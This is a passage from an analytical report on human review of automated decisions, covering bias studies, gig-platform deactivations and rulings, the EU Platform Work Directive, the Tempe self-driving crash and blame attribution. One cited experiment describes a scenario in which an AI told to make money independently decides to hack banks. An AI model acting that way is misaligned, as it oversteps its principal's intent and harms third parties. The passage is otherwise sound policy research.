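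Both findings could be true of the same office. If a clerk gets 80% of cases right, the software 90% and the two together 85%, then giving the clerk the software raises accuracy, but having the clerk review the software's decisions lowers it. Organisations that buy decision aids tend to compare the combination with the clerk alone. A mandate for human review adds a person to a machine, so the relevant comparison is with the software alone, which is less favourable to the combination.

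The pooled figures are still a poor guide to any particular mandate. Results varied widely between experiments, and the 2026 update leaves out simple predictive models, which include many of the risk scores that officials review. The experiments also measured how well people did a task, but a review may exist partly to give someone a hearing or to hold an official accountable.

Vaccaro and colleagues found better results when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task, which is relevant to how organisations arrange review. This is only a correlation, since the experiments differed in many other ways. But it fits the evidence from Allegheny County, where workers contributed what they had heard on the phone. A bank clerk who tries to improve on the software's score using the same data has no such information to add.

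### Fairness when people choose which advice to follow

Even a tool that treats two groups alike can produce unequal results if people follow it selectively. In Virginia, judges who departed from the tool's advice tended to give Black defendants longer sentences, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi. In Kentucky, Albright found in an earlier version of the study that lenient recommendations widened the gap in lenient bail between Black and white defendants with identical risk scores, and that some judges followed the recommendations more than others. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite earlier research that found such a gap arose because judges in whiter counties complied more and because judges overrode low and moderate risk ratings more often when the defendant was Black.

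A court could therefore adopt a lenient tool, let its judges make the final decision, and end up with a wider racial gap than before, and no one would find the cause by auditing the algorithm. In Allegheny County, however, the tool did not significantly widen or narrow existing disparities. In Dane County, Imai and colleagues found little effect on racial differences in the preliminary data, but some signs that the score increased an existing difference between men and women.

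Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc call the tendency to follow advice mainly when it matches a stereotype "selective adherence". They tested for it in experiments in the Netherlands, published in 2023. In one with 904 participants, people were more likely to follow advice that fitted stereotypes about a group. This was equally true whether the advice came from an algorithm or a human expert. They found no automation bias in the experiments.

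Selective adherence did not reappear when Alon-Barkat and Busuioc repeated the experiment with 1,345 civil servants. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal had recently made headlines. The authorities had wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, and an algorithm with discriminatory results had played a part. The researchers suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, selective adherence is not inevitable, though the effect of a scandal may wear off.

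In a 2019 study, Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked laypeople to predict whether defendants would offend or miss court. Participants who saw an algorithm's risk score made more accurate predictions than those who didn't, but they still did worse than the algorithm alone. The score also pushed their predictions towards higher risk for Black defendants and lower risk for white ones. The participants were not judges and their predictions didn't affect anyone's liberty, so the size of the effect may be different in court.

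In the largest of these fairness experiments, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI system that was either biased or designed to be fair. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues ran the experiment for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre and reported it in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025).

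The centre's EU Policy Lab (2025) found that participants were just as likely to follow the biased system as the fair one. The fair system reduced gender bias in their decisions but did not eliminate it. An earlier account from the EU Policy Lab (2024) reported that participants largely ignored the AI's advice, yet human oversight still failed to prevent discrimination. Having a person check the recommendations did not make up for an unfair system.

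A reviewer is unlikely to notice this kind of bias by looking at individual cases. If hiring software takes five points off every woman's score, a recruiter who sees a woman with 68 points has no reason to think she should have had 73. To detect the difference, someone has to compare the scores of many men and women with similar qualifications. An employer could do that without having the recruiter review any applications.

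## Human review of suspensions, dismissals and pay in platform work

The judges, screeners and recruiters in these studies all saw each case before anything happened to the person. When a work platform such as Uber blocks a driver's account, staff may see the case only after the driver has stopped earning, or never. Platforms call such a block a deactivation, whether temporary or permanent. Deactivation is part of algorithmic management, the use of software to assign, monitor, pay, rate, suspend or dismiss workers. About 43 million people in the EU work through apps, according to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026).

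### From a flag to a blocked account

Uber's system for catching fraud is probably the best-documented example, because drivers took the company to court over it. According to *Uber judgment*, an account of the case by the law firm BDK Advokati, software called ERAF used dozens of rules to check for fraud. The behavior Uber's systems treated as suspicious included taking unnecessary detours to inflate the fare and accepting trips without intending to complete them, according to Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*.

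A flag could lead to a warning and a temporary block. Uber's risk team in Kraków, Poland, was then supposed to investigate, and two of its members made the final decision. The driver got a message that Uber had permanently closed the account for fraud. Three of the four drivers in the court case received no details of the alleged fraud.

Suppose police close a bridge and a driver takes a route six kilometres longer than usual. The software registers a detour and a higher fare. An employee who opens the trip record sees the same detour, so she can recognise the mistake only if she looks up road closures or asks the driver. If she does this before his account is blocked, he loses nothing. If she does it during a temporary block, he may lose a few days' income. If nobody checks until he complains, he first has to work out which trip led to the block.

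Low ratings can also lead to a block. The software compares a driver's average customer rating with a minimum, which leaves less for a reviewer to investigate. The average may be calculated correctly even if some passengers marked the driver down for traffic or his accent. A reviewer would have to read the comments and decide whether the ratings fairly measure his work.

Software can also cut a worker's income without blocking the account. Ola, another ride-hailing company, automatically deducted money from drivers when its system classed a ride as invalid. Simet and Bacciarelli, who work for Human Rights Watch, cite a 2020 ruling by a court in Bologna that Deliveroo's system unlawfully reduced riders' access to shifts if they had missed work, even when they were ill or on strike. Riders may never learn why they can't get good shifts, though they would notice a blocked account immediately.

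The threat of deactivation affects workers even if it is never carried out. In Human Rights Watch's research across a dozen countries, drivers said they had accepted unsafe rides because refusing could lower their ratings and put their accounts at risk. A careful review of every deactivation would not help a driver who takes such a ride to avoid one.

### The 2021 rulings on Uber and Ola

The drivers who sued Uber and Ola were mostly based in Britain and had the support of the App Drivers & Couriers Union (ADCU). They brought their cases in Amsterdam under the GDPR, and the district court ruled on three of them in March 2021.

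In the deactivation case, Uber argued that its software only flagged possible fraud, which a specialised team then investigated using internal protocols and its own experience. Deactivation required a unanimous decision by two employees, according to De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making*. The court found that this was meaningful human intervention, so Article 22 did not apply.

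The court had not tested Uber's description. *The Ola & Uber judgments* (Gellert, van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) explains that Dutch civil procedure treats a statement as proven if the other side does not contest it, and the drivers had not contested this one. The paper nevertheless considers the case clear-cut because a whole team had taken the decisions. In principle, two trained investigators who must agree are a much stronger safeguard than a bank clerk who signs alone.

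In the other two cases, the main question was whether automated decisions affected the drivers significantly. The court held that the drivers had not shown this for Uber's matching of passengers with drivers, or for Ola's earning profiles, detection of irregularities and assignment of trips. It held that Ola's deductions for invalid rides did have a significant effect, because they affected the drivers' rights under their contracts. Ola had to disclose the main criteria behind the deductions and the role of each, so that drivers could check whether the decisions were correct. Gellert and colleagues believed this was the first time a European court had recognised such a right to an explanation.

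The distinction is a little odd economically. A deduction from a single fare counted as significant, while the system that decides which trips a driver gets did not, although it could easily affect the driver's income more. But the drivers had to prove the effect, and a deduction is much easier to prove than a trip that went to someone else.

A separate Dutch judgment, made public in April 2021, ordered Uber to reinstate six drivers. The court ruled by default after Uber failed to appear, so the judgment provides no evidence about the company's reviewers. Computer Weekly's *Uber ordered to reinstate six drivers fired by automated process* reports that Uber said it had only just learned of the case.

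### What Uber could not show on appeal

On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reversed the deactivation ruling for three of the four drivers. Uber again described its software and its two employees, and added that its protocols required the employees to analyse facts beyond the software's information. This time Uber had to show what the employees had actually done.

The court found that the review was not "much more than a purely symbolic act" (Fountain Court Chambers, 2023). Uber had not explained how its employees influenced the decisions, and there was no evidence that it had contacted the three drivers or let them respond. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, it also gave no examples or figures for cases in which the risk team had spoken to a driver after a temporary block and then decided whether to make it permanent. TaxiPoint's *Uber and Ola Cabs lose fresh data rights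 ruling brought to Amsterdam* notes that Uber had not made clear what qualifications and level of knowledge the reviewers had.

The fourth driver lost. Nobody disputed that Uber had interviewed him before deactivating his account, and the court considered the interview enough to make real human intervention plausible.

Most of the difference between the two rulings comes from the evidence. The appeal court found that Uber could not back up its description of the Kraków team's work. The court had no override rate or record of the time spent on each case, and it did not find that the team approved every flag. The ruling is more useful to workers than a finding about one team's habits would have been, because drivers cannot see how reviewers work. A company that wants to rely on its reviewers needs some record of what they contributed.

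An interview is sensible evidence of human review, since the driver who crossed the city by another bridge can explain why. But it can also be a formality if an employee telephones every flagged driver for two minutes, writes down the explanation and deactivates the account as planned. The court did not have to decide how carefully Uber had considered the fourth driver's answers.

Hearing the driver matters more because of where the reviewers are. A reviewer in Kraków can properly review a London trip if she has the right information, but she is less likely to know that a particular road floods or that a stadium empties at ten o'clock, so she has more need of the driver's account.

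### An explanation for three drivers out of four

The three successful drivers were entitled to information about the logic of the software. Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit* ("Explain it to me one more time"), reports that Uber and Ola had to disclose the factors behind their decisions and the weight of each factor at an aggregate level, completely enough for drivers to understand the reasons. The companies objected that disclosure would reveal trade secrets, but the court replied that this justified withholding only part of the information.

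Drivers also largely won access to information about how the companies matched them with passengers, calculated fares and scored the probability of fraud. Their claims about pay and work allocation were therefore considerably more successful than in 2021.

The fourth driver did not get an explanation. The court held that the GDPR's right to information about the logic behind a decision covers only decisions that fall under Article 22, and Uber's interview had taken his case outside that article. Metikoš thinks this reading is too narrow. The text can support a wider right, and in 2020 Austria's data protection regulator granted such a request although the decision was not fully automated. Even when a person makes the final decision, an algorithm can play a crucial part in it, and the person affected has the same reason to want to know how the algorithm works. The driver might have convinced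 the interviewer about the bridge if he had known that the fraud flag came from that trip.

Uber was slow to comply even with the narrower right. ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply with* reports that in October 2023 the district court found Uber had still not given two drivers the required information. Uber had sent them more details about its human review, which the appeal court had already dismissed as symbolic, but nothing meaningful about the profiling. The penalty covered 146 days at €4,000 a day. The judge suggested that Uber might be deliberately withholding information to avoid revealing details of its business model.

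In May 2025 the Dutch body that handles complaints under the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies also criticised Uber's deactivations. It found that they did not meet the guidelines' expectations on transparency, non-discrimination and effective grievance mechanisms, but its findings carry no penalty.

### Foodinho's riders

In 2021 the Italian data protection regulator, the Garante, fined Foodinho, a subsidiary of the delivery company Glovo, €2.6 million. Foodinho gave each rider an "excellence" score, based partly on feedback from customers and restaurants, and let riders with higher scores book shifts earlier. The Garante found that the company had not provided the safeguards that Article 22 requires for automated decisions, including a way for riders to obtain human intervention and contest the result. The case concerned human review on request, and it covered access to work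 as well as blocked accounts.

The Garante fined Foodinho another €5 million in November 2024, after an investigation that covered more than 35,000 riders. It opened the investigation because of a message that Foodinho sent to a rider who had died in a road accident in Florence in 2022 while making a delivery. In the message, Foodinho told him that it had deactivated his account for breaking its terms. A person who knew why the delivery had failed would probably not have sent it.

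The regulator again found that riders had no adequate way to get a person to reconsider automated decisions. It ordered Foodinho to rewrite the messages it sends about blocked accounts and banned the company from further processing riders' biometric data, which it used for facial recognition. The 2021 fine, which came to less than €140 for each of the roughly 19,000 riders concerned, seems to have done little to improve the company's human review, since the second decision repeats a central criticism from the first.

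### The Dutch regulator's fine on Uber

In August 2026, the Dutch data protection regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, imposed a much larger fine on Uber of €824,990,000. Sterling reports that this would be the second-largest fine yet under the GDPR.

The case began when the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation, took complaints from 171 French drivers to the French regulator, the CNIL. The Dutch regulator handled the investigation because Uber's European headquarters are in the Netherlands. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* places the incidents between 2018 and 2022 and notes that Uber has since stopped the violations. The same complaints had already led to fines of €10 million in 2023, for failing to inform drivers, and €290 million in 2024, for transferring their data outside the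 EU.

The regulator found that Uber had automatically suspended drivers its systems flagged for suspected fraud. Drivers with low customer ratings faced temporary suspension and, if the ratings stayed low, permanent deactivation. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) refers to a "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions. The regulator also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about them.

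Uber rejects the decision and has appealed, and no court has yet given a final ruling. The company says its policies include human reviews and let drivers dispute suspensions. It says the fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it never permanently deactivated those accounts without human review. It also denies ever automating permanent deactivations for low ratings, which contradicts the regulator.

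Uber's argument about fraud is weaker than its argument about ratings. Even if a person reviewed every permanent deactivation, the driver had already lost income during the temporary suspension. The regulator treats that suspension as a significant decision in its own right, so a later review does not make it lawful. For permanent deactivations over low ratings, the two sides disagree about whether a person approved each one, and approval records should help the court settle this.

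Uber also considers the fine disproportionate because few drivers were affected. It says 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. That figure excludes other years and all drivers suspended for suspected fraud, so it cannot be used to calculate a penalty per driver. The regulator calculated the fine as a fraction of Uber's annual turnover in 2025. Drivers receive none of the money, but PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped them seek their data, is preparing a class action for compensation.

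In the 2023 case, two employees had at least formally decided, and the court had to judge whether they contributed anything. The 2026 case led to a fine because the regulator found that software had blocked the accounts with nobody involved. The absence of a reviewer should be much easier to prove than a merely nominal review, since a log can show that a block followed a flag within a second and that no employee had opened the case.

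The size of the fine is therefore weak evidence of how well regulators can detect rubber-stamping. If a platform responded by hiring someone to approve every suspension, a driver or regulator would first have to challenge the platform's account of what that person does.

### Articles 10 and 11 of the Platform Work Directive

The EU's 2024 Platform Work Directive regulates these decisions more directly. Many of its provisions help workers prove that they are employees, but Articles 10 and 11 also protect people who are genuinely self-employed. Article 11 does not cover those who count as "business users" under a separate EU regulation on online platforms.

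Article 10 requires platforms to have enough staff to oversee the effects of individual decisions that automated systems take or support. At least every two years, platforms must evaluate these effects together with workers' representatives. The staff responsible must have the competence, training and authority for the job, including the power to override automated decisions. If they find a high risk of discrimination, or that decisions have infringed workers' rights, the platform must take steps to prevent such decisions in future, which can include changing the system or switching it off.

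The platform may not dismiss, discipline or otherwise penalise these staff for doing their job. Neither Article 22 nor the AI Act's duty to assign people to oversight contains such an explicit protection. The protection addresses the kind of pressure faced by the Polish employment counsellors, whose managers discouraged them from changing the software's results. But it will be hard to enforce against less open pressure. For example, a manager could deny a reviewer a bonus for closing too few cases without mentioning that she was slow because she kept overriding the software.

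Article 10 also requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account or contract, or any other decision that does equivalent harm. It therefore covers the temporary suspension at the start of the process as well as the final dismissal. It is stricter than Article 22 because it has no exception for contracts or consent, so a platform cannot avoid it by adding a consent box to its app.

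The strictness makes it harder for a platform to act quickly. If a passenger reports an assault at three in the morning, the platform must have someone available to suspend the driver. That is reasonable to expect of a large ride-hailing company, but suspensions for suspected fraud are probably far more common. If a platform suspends 500 accounts a day and a proper check takes ten minutes, it needs about 11 full-time reviewers. At 30 seconds per check, one person could review all 500 in just over four hours.

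The directive does not clearly rule out the 30-second check. It sets standards of competence, training and authority for the staff who oversee the system, but requires only that "a human being" make the decision to suspend someone. A platform could argue that the person who approves suspensions need not meet those standards. Courts may well reject this argument, because the article's purpose is effective oversight and a signature without any assessment would defeat that purpose.

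Under Article 11, a worker can ask the platform to explain any decision that an automated system took or supported. The platform must give her a contact person with whom she can discuss the facts and the reasons, and that person must have the necessary competence, training and authority. If the platform restricts, suspends or closes her account, or refuses to pay for work she has done, it must give her written reasons by the day the decision takes effect.

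The worker can then ask the platform to review the decision, and the platform must answer in writing within two weeks. The answer has to be "sufficiently precise and adequately substantiated", so repeating that she broke the terms of service should not be enough. If the decision infringed her rights, the platform must correct it within two weeks of making the decision or, where that is impossible, offer adequate compensation.

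The period for correcting a decision may end before the platform has to reply to a request for review. Suppose a platform suspends a driver on 1 June and gives its reasons the same day. She spends two days gathering evidence and requests a review on 3 June. The platform has until 17 June to reply, but the correction period ends on 15 June if it runs from the original suspension. The directive also does not require the platform to restore her account while it considers the request, so she could go more than two weeks without income even if the platform replies on time.

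Pay gets weaker protection than access to the account. A person must decide on a pay cut only if the cut does harm equivalent to a suspension. An automatic deduction like Ola's could therefore continue, subject to Article 22. If the deduction amounts to a refusal to pay for completed work, the driver gets written reasons and can demand a review. A driver offered a low fare in advance can ask for an explanation and a review, but she gets written reasons automatically only if the decision affects an essential aspect of her contract.

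### Decisions that software only "supported"

Article 11 avoids the main difficulty with Article 22 because it covers decisions "taken or supported" by an automated system, so a driver does not have to prove that a reviewer contributed nothing. If a person relied on a fraud flag produced by software, the driver has the right to reasons and a review, however much work that person did.

| How the platform suspends the driver | Article 22 of the GDPR | Platform Work Directive |
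|---|---|---|
| Software blocks the account on its own | Applies, so the platform needs an exception and must provide safeguards | Unlawful, because no human took the decision |
| An employee approves the flag without looking further | Applies if the review was only symbolic, which the parties may dispute | Written reasons and a review on request |
| An employee interviews the driver and then decides | Does not apply | Written reasons and a review on request |

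Under the directive, the fourth Uber driver would have kept his right to an explanation despite the interview. A platform can no longer avoid that duty by adding a reviewer, however careful, which removes one of the main incentives for token review under Article 22. California's SB 947 leaves employers more room for argument because it depends on whether they relied "solely" or "primarily" on software.

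However, platforms still have another incentive to keep reviews brief. Since a human must take every decision to suspend or dismiss, a platform needs a person's name on each one, and getting it with a quick click takes the least staff time. Having to give written reasons may discourage this, because a reviewer who must explain which trip was suspicious, and later answer the driver's objections, has to look at the trip at some point. But software can also draft the reasons and the reply, and an employee could approve both as routinely as she approved the suspension.

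### Four countries on time

EU member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so on time, according to an EUobserver survey reported in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026). A day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli had listed all of these countries except Lithuania.

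About ten other states had finished consulting employers and unions or published work plans. Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had implemented parts of the directive, and Malta and Cyprus already had laws that give platform workers employment status. Eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft. *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* (Stawiska, 2026) reports that unions fear some governments will use the opportunity to weaken existing labour law.

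The delay matters because a worker generally cannot enforce a directive against a private company until national law implements it. A suspended driver in Tallinn can rely on the Estonian version of these rules, but a driver in Berlin still has only Article 22 and German law. If the platform says a human reviewed her suspension, she has to show that the review was symbolic.

On the day of the deadline, the European Commission urged governments to implement the directive "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026). The Commission can take governments that miss the deadline to the EU's Court of Justice, which can fine them, but such cases take years. In 2025 the court ordered Germany to pay €34 million for implementing a directive on whistle-blowers late.

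### Deactivation rules outside the EU

Seattle's ordinance on deactivation, in force since January 2025, normally requires a platform to give workers 14 days' notice so that they can respond before losing access. The platform must also supply the records behind its decision and provide for human review. The platform can act immediately in cases of egregious misconduct. The ordinance also limits the grounds for deactivation, so a platform may not remove a worker solely because of an average customer rating. The EU directive has no such rule, so a European platform may dismiss a driver over a low average rating if a person takes the decision and the dismissal is otherwise lawful.

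That difference affects what a human reviewer can achieve. If company policy requires deactivation below 4.6 stars and a driver has 4.5, even the most careful reviewer can only confirm that the rating is correct. In Seattle, the reviewer would need another reason to deactivate the driver, and would have to look at what the driver did to find one.

Australia relies more on an outside tribunal. Its Digital Labour Platform Deactivation Code, which took effect in February 2025, generally requires a platform to give a worker written notice of the reasons and a chance to respond. The worker must also be able to deal with a human representative. A worker who considers the deactivation unfair can apply to the Fair Work Commission, the national employment tribunal, which can order the platform to restore the account and make up lost pay. This protection normally requires at least six months of regular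 work through the platform. Short suspensions, such as those over suspected fraud, can fall outside it.

Like California's independent medical review, the tribunal can correct a decision without proof that the first reviewer rubber-stamped it. But a tribunal can hear only a few cases, and a driver suspended for four days is unlikely to think it worth applying. The EU's rule that a person must decide every suspension is aimed at these short ones.

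The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, adopted a convention on platform work on 12 June 2026. Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026) describes it as the first global treaty with binding labour standards for such work. The vote was 406 to 8, with 36 abstentions, according to ICA's *ILC adopts first Treaty on Decent Work in the Platform Economy*. Like the EU's rules on algorithms, the convention covers both employees and self-employed workers, as Eurofound's *Adoption of ILO Convention No. 193* (2026) explains.

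Under the ILO's 2026 convention on platform work, workers should have access to an explanation and human review of significant automated decisions, including decisions not to pay them, according to Digital Watch's *ILO adopts Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention 2026 for digital*. This resembles review on request more than the EU's requirement that a person make the original decision. The convention binds only countries that ratify it, so for now it is mainly a model for national laws.

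### How many blocked workers get their accounts back

There is little good data on how often review leads to reinstatement. In a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, nearly a third said that an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and platforms later cleared nearly half of those workers of wrongdoing.

If those proportions are roughly typical, many suspensions are overturned on review, which is a strong argument for reviewing them before they take effect. But the survey relies on workers' own accounts and covers one American state. It may also overstate the share who are cleared, because workers removed permanently may have left this kind of work and be harder for researchers to find. Some platforms may also restore an account because they lack proof of wrongdoing, without having established that the worker did nothing wrong.

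Platforms' own figures would also need careful reading. Suppose a platform blocks 1,000 drivers, 200 of them ask for a review, and it reinstates 90. It could report that it reversed 45% of the decisions it reviewed or 9% of all its blocks. If the 800 who did not ask were innocent just as often, another 360 would have lost their accounts wrongly. The real number is probably lower, since drivers who know they cheated have less reason to object. But it is unlikely to be zero, because some innocent drivers will have given up, moved to another app or not understood the message.

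The directive could produce better figures because it requires platforms to evaluate the effects of individual decisions every two years and share the results with workers' representatives. Authorities and workers can also request the results. However, the directive does not require platforms to publish reinstatement rates or recheck a sample of uncontested blocks.

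## Who answers for a decision the reviewer only signed

An employee who approves a platform's fraud flags without opening the trip records has almost no influence over which drivers lose their accounts. But her name is on each decision, so if the platform blocks a driver wrongly, it can treat the mistake as hers. A nominal review can therefore shift blame to someone who had no real power over the decision.

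### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Madeleine Clare Elish, 2019) describes how the human operator closest to a highly automated system may take the moral and legal blame for a failure she had limited control over. The name comes from the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. Blaming the operator protects the technology's reputation in a similar way.

Elish thinks this is more than ordinary scapegoating, because how a system is set up can determine in advance who will look guilty. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of an Air France plane, the autopilot disconnected, and the confused pilots stalled the plane, killing all 228 people on board. Regulators consider an autopilot to be working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. By that standard the autopilot had not malfunctioned, so only the pilots could be at fault.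 Airbus had already begun replacing sensors of this type because of icing, but not yet the ones on this plane.

Elish accepts that it is reasonable to hold people accountable, since machines cannot answer to society. But she objects that "human error" usually means the operator's error and rarely the designer's.

Blame does not always fall on the operator. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses while indicating to technicians that it had delivered no dose. By the time the public heard, investigators had spent months on the case and traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish therefore expects moral crumple zones mainly after sudden, well-publicised accidents. A wrongly refused loan is neither sudden nor well publicised, so the clerk who signed the refusal may escape blame because nobody investigates it.

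### The safety driver in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was behind the wheel to take over if the software failed. Elish discussed the crash before the outcome of the case was known, and thought self-driving cars would probably create moral crumple zones.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, found serious failures by both the driver and the company. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else. Each time, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict her path. It recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact,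 then delayed braking for a second, partly to let the driver take control. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking, which might have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

Vasquez spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a video. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash. It named her inattention as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its drivers, and failure to guard against complacency. Uber had installed cameras facing the drivers, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings.

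Only Vasquez faced criminal charges. In a March 2019 letter, county prosecutor Polk (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability" on Uber's part, without explaining why. Vasquez was later charged with negligent homicide, pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and received three years' supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). Her lawyers said she had been looking at a work messaging program and that the video was playing on another phone. They also argued that Uber shared the blame because it had put her in the car without a second employee.

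The case fits Elish's concept only in part. Vasquez had a steering wheel, a brake and enough time to use them, which gave her far more control than a clerk who sees only a score. She deserved some of the blame, but she had no say in how the software braked or how many people Uber put in the car. The investigators also found fault with the technology, and Uber later kept the Volvo's emergency braking on and removed the one-second delay. However, the NTSB does not determine legal liability, and US law bars the use of its reports as evidence in civil claims for damages.

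### How people share out blame

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 1,801 participants. The researchers described a mistake by a two-member team at a bank, such as discrimination against loan applicants, without indicating which member had caused it. Participants gave the human employee 7 to 14 more points of responsibility out of 100 when the teammate was an AI system than when it was another person, even when they imagined themselves as the employee. They seem to have regarded the AI as less free to act on its own than a person, and so less responsible.

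These were imagined cases, and the two teammates did the same job. An actual reviewer has formal power to overrule the software, which might attract even more blame. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) reports a different experiment, in which one party told another to make money and the second independently decided to hack banks. Participants put more blame on whichever party did the hacking, human or AI. A reviewer's signature is often the last act before a decision takes effect, but a reviewer who rubber-stamps has not independently decided anything.

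Reviewers may feel less responsible when they have no real choice. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people oversaw a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. The screen always listed six possible actions, of which an AI system made six, four, two or one available, depending on the group. Participants could also reject all the actions, but did so in fewer than 2% of decisions. After a crash that nobody could have prevented, participants with one available action felt less responsible than the others. Having two options was enough to remove the difference.

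Together, the experiments suggest that a reviewer with only an "approve" button could feel little responsibility for a mistake while outsiders hold her responsible. The participants who saw only one option felt less responsible themselves but did not hold the drone's developer any more responsible.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases where generative AI had contributed to harm. About 36% assigned some of the fault to the AI. The researchers then told everyone that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again.

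Suppose a juror first assigns 10% to the victim, 40% to the company that deployed the AI, 35% to the person using it and 15% to the AI. If the company takes over the AI's share, its own share rises to 55%. One participant who started with these figures made that change. Another ended with 25% for the victim, 30% for the company and 45% for the user, so the company's share fell from 40% to 30%.

In 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI, some of the AI's share went to the user or the victim. Many of these participants may have scaled up everyone's share in proportion. Allowing for that, the user or victim still received extra blame in 26 of 95 answers. The users in these stories were not official reviewers, so the figures are only a rough guide to what would happen to a bank clerk.

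In a civil case, the clerk may pay nothing even if she is blamed, because employers generally have to pay for their employees' negligence at work. Nguyen and colleagues cite a Pennsylvania case in which a jury put 19% of the fault on an employee and 45% on the employer, and the court held the employer responsible for the combined 64%. The software vendor may therefore be the company that gains from blaming a reviewer. Colorado's new law divides fault in discrimination cases between developers and deployers, so a vendor has a reason to argue that the deployer's reviewer should have caught the error.

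The EU AI Act's oversight duties also fall on organisations. Individual reviewers are more exposed to discipline, damaged reputations and, as in Tempe, criminal charges. The Platform Work Directive is unusual in explicitly protecting reviewers.

### Green's case against oversight mandates

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Ben Green (2021) argues that oversight mandates themselves help agencies avoid accountability. Green surveyed 41 documents from around the world, including laws, bills, official guidance and material on controversial risk tools, and sorted them by the role they give people.

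| Main requirement | Documents | Green's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict "solely" automated decisions | 20 | Even nominal human involvement can avoid the restriction |
| Preserve human discretion | 14 | People often override algorithms in the wrong cases |
| Ensure "meaningful" human input | 7 | Authority to override, explanations and training do not reliably produce better decisions |

The first part of the argument is the empirical claim that people cannot reliably do what these policies ask. Agencies usually adopt an algorithm because they expect it to predict better than their staff, then ask the same staff to check its predictions. Green considers checking a prediction harder than making one unaided.

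Suppose a legislature worries that an algorithm is inaccurate or ignores something important, but allows it on condition that a person makes the final decision. If that person cannot correct the algorithm's faults, the legislature's objection still stands, but an agency is now using the algorithm with official approval. Green thinks a tool that people would trust only with frequent overrides should be improved or abandoned.

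Requiring human review also lets agencies describe the same tool in two ways. Austria's employment service praised its algorithm for objectivity and precision, but when critics raised concerns, it called the output a "second opinion" that staff had to review. Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man after a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed "sloppy" detective work and disciplined the officers involved, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The technology's vendors also blamed the investigators. Green places more responsibility on the chief and the vendors, who had chosen to deploy such a system.

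The first claim now looks too broad. Child-welfare workers in Allegheny County resisted faulty scores, as Green acknowledges, and judges in Dane County did better than their risk tool would have alone. But most judges in the study by Angelova and colleagues did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, so a legislature still cannot assume that oversight will work.

Green's point about accountability would apply even if reviewers caught most errors, because agency leaders could still use them to deflect criticism of the decision to buy the tool. However, Green supports this mainly with examples, and it is hard to know whether the Detroit police chief would have accepted more blame if no detective had been involved.

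### Replies to Green

Supporters of a human requirement can reply that a poor check is better than none. In the earlier benefits office example, reviewers missed most of the software's errors but still reduced wrong decisions from 500 to 480.

That reply assumes the office would use the software either way, which Green disputes. Suppose officials working without it would have made 400 wrong decisions, and the legislature allowed the software only because it trusted the reviewers. Then the mandate has led to 80 more errors, even though the reviewers corrected some of the software's errors. If officials alone would have made 700, the same mandate has prevented 220. The reply therefore depends on how many errors officials made without the software, and on whether the legislature would have allowed the software without a reviewer.

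Another reply is that a named official makes a decision easier to challenge. A court or tribunal can ask her what she read and why she reached her conclusion, then compare her answers with the records. The Amsterdam appeal court similarly asked Uber to show what its reviewers had contributed.

An appeal does not always need a named individual. The agency or company can be legally responsible for an automated decision, and courts can order it to produce records and reasons. An official who remembers nothing about a file she approved in four seconds can add little to those records. Naming her helps the person affected only if there is also a duty to give reasons and a body that can overturn the decision.

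### The judge's signature in Loomis

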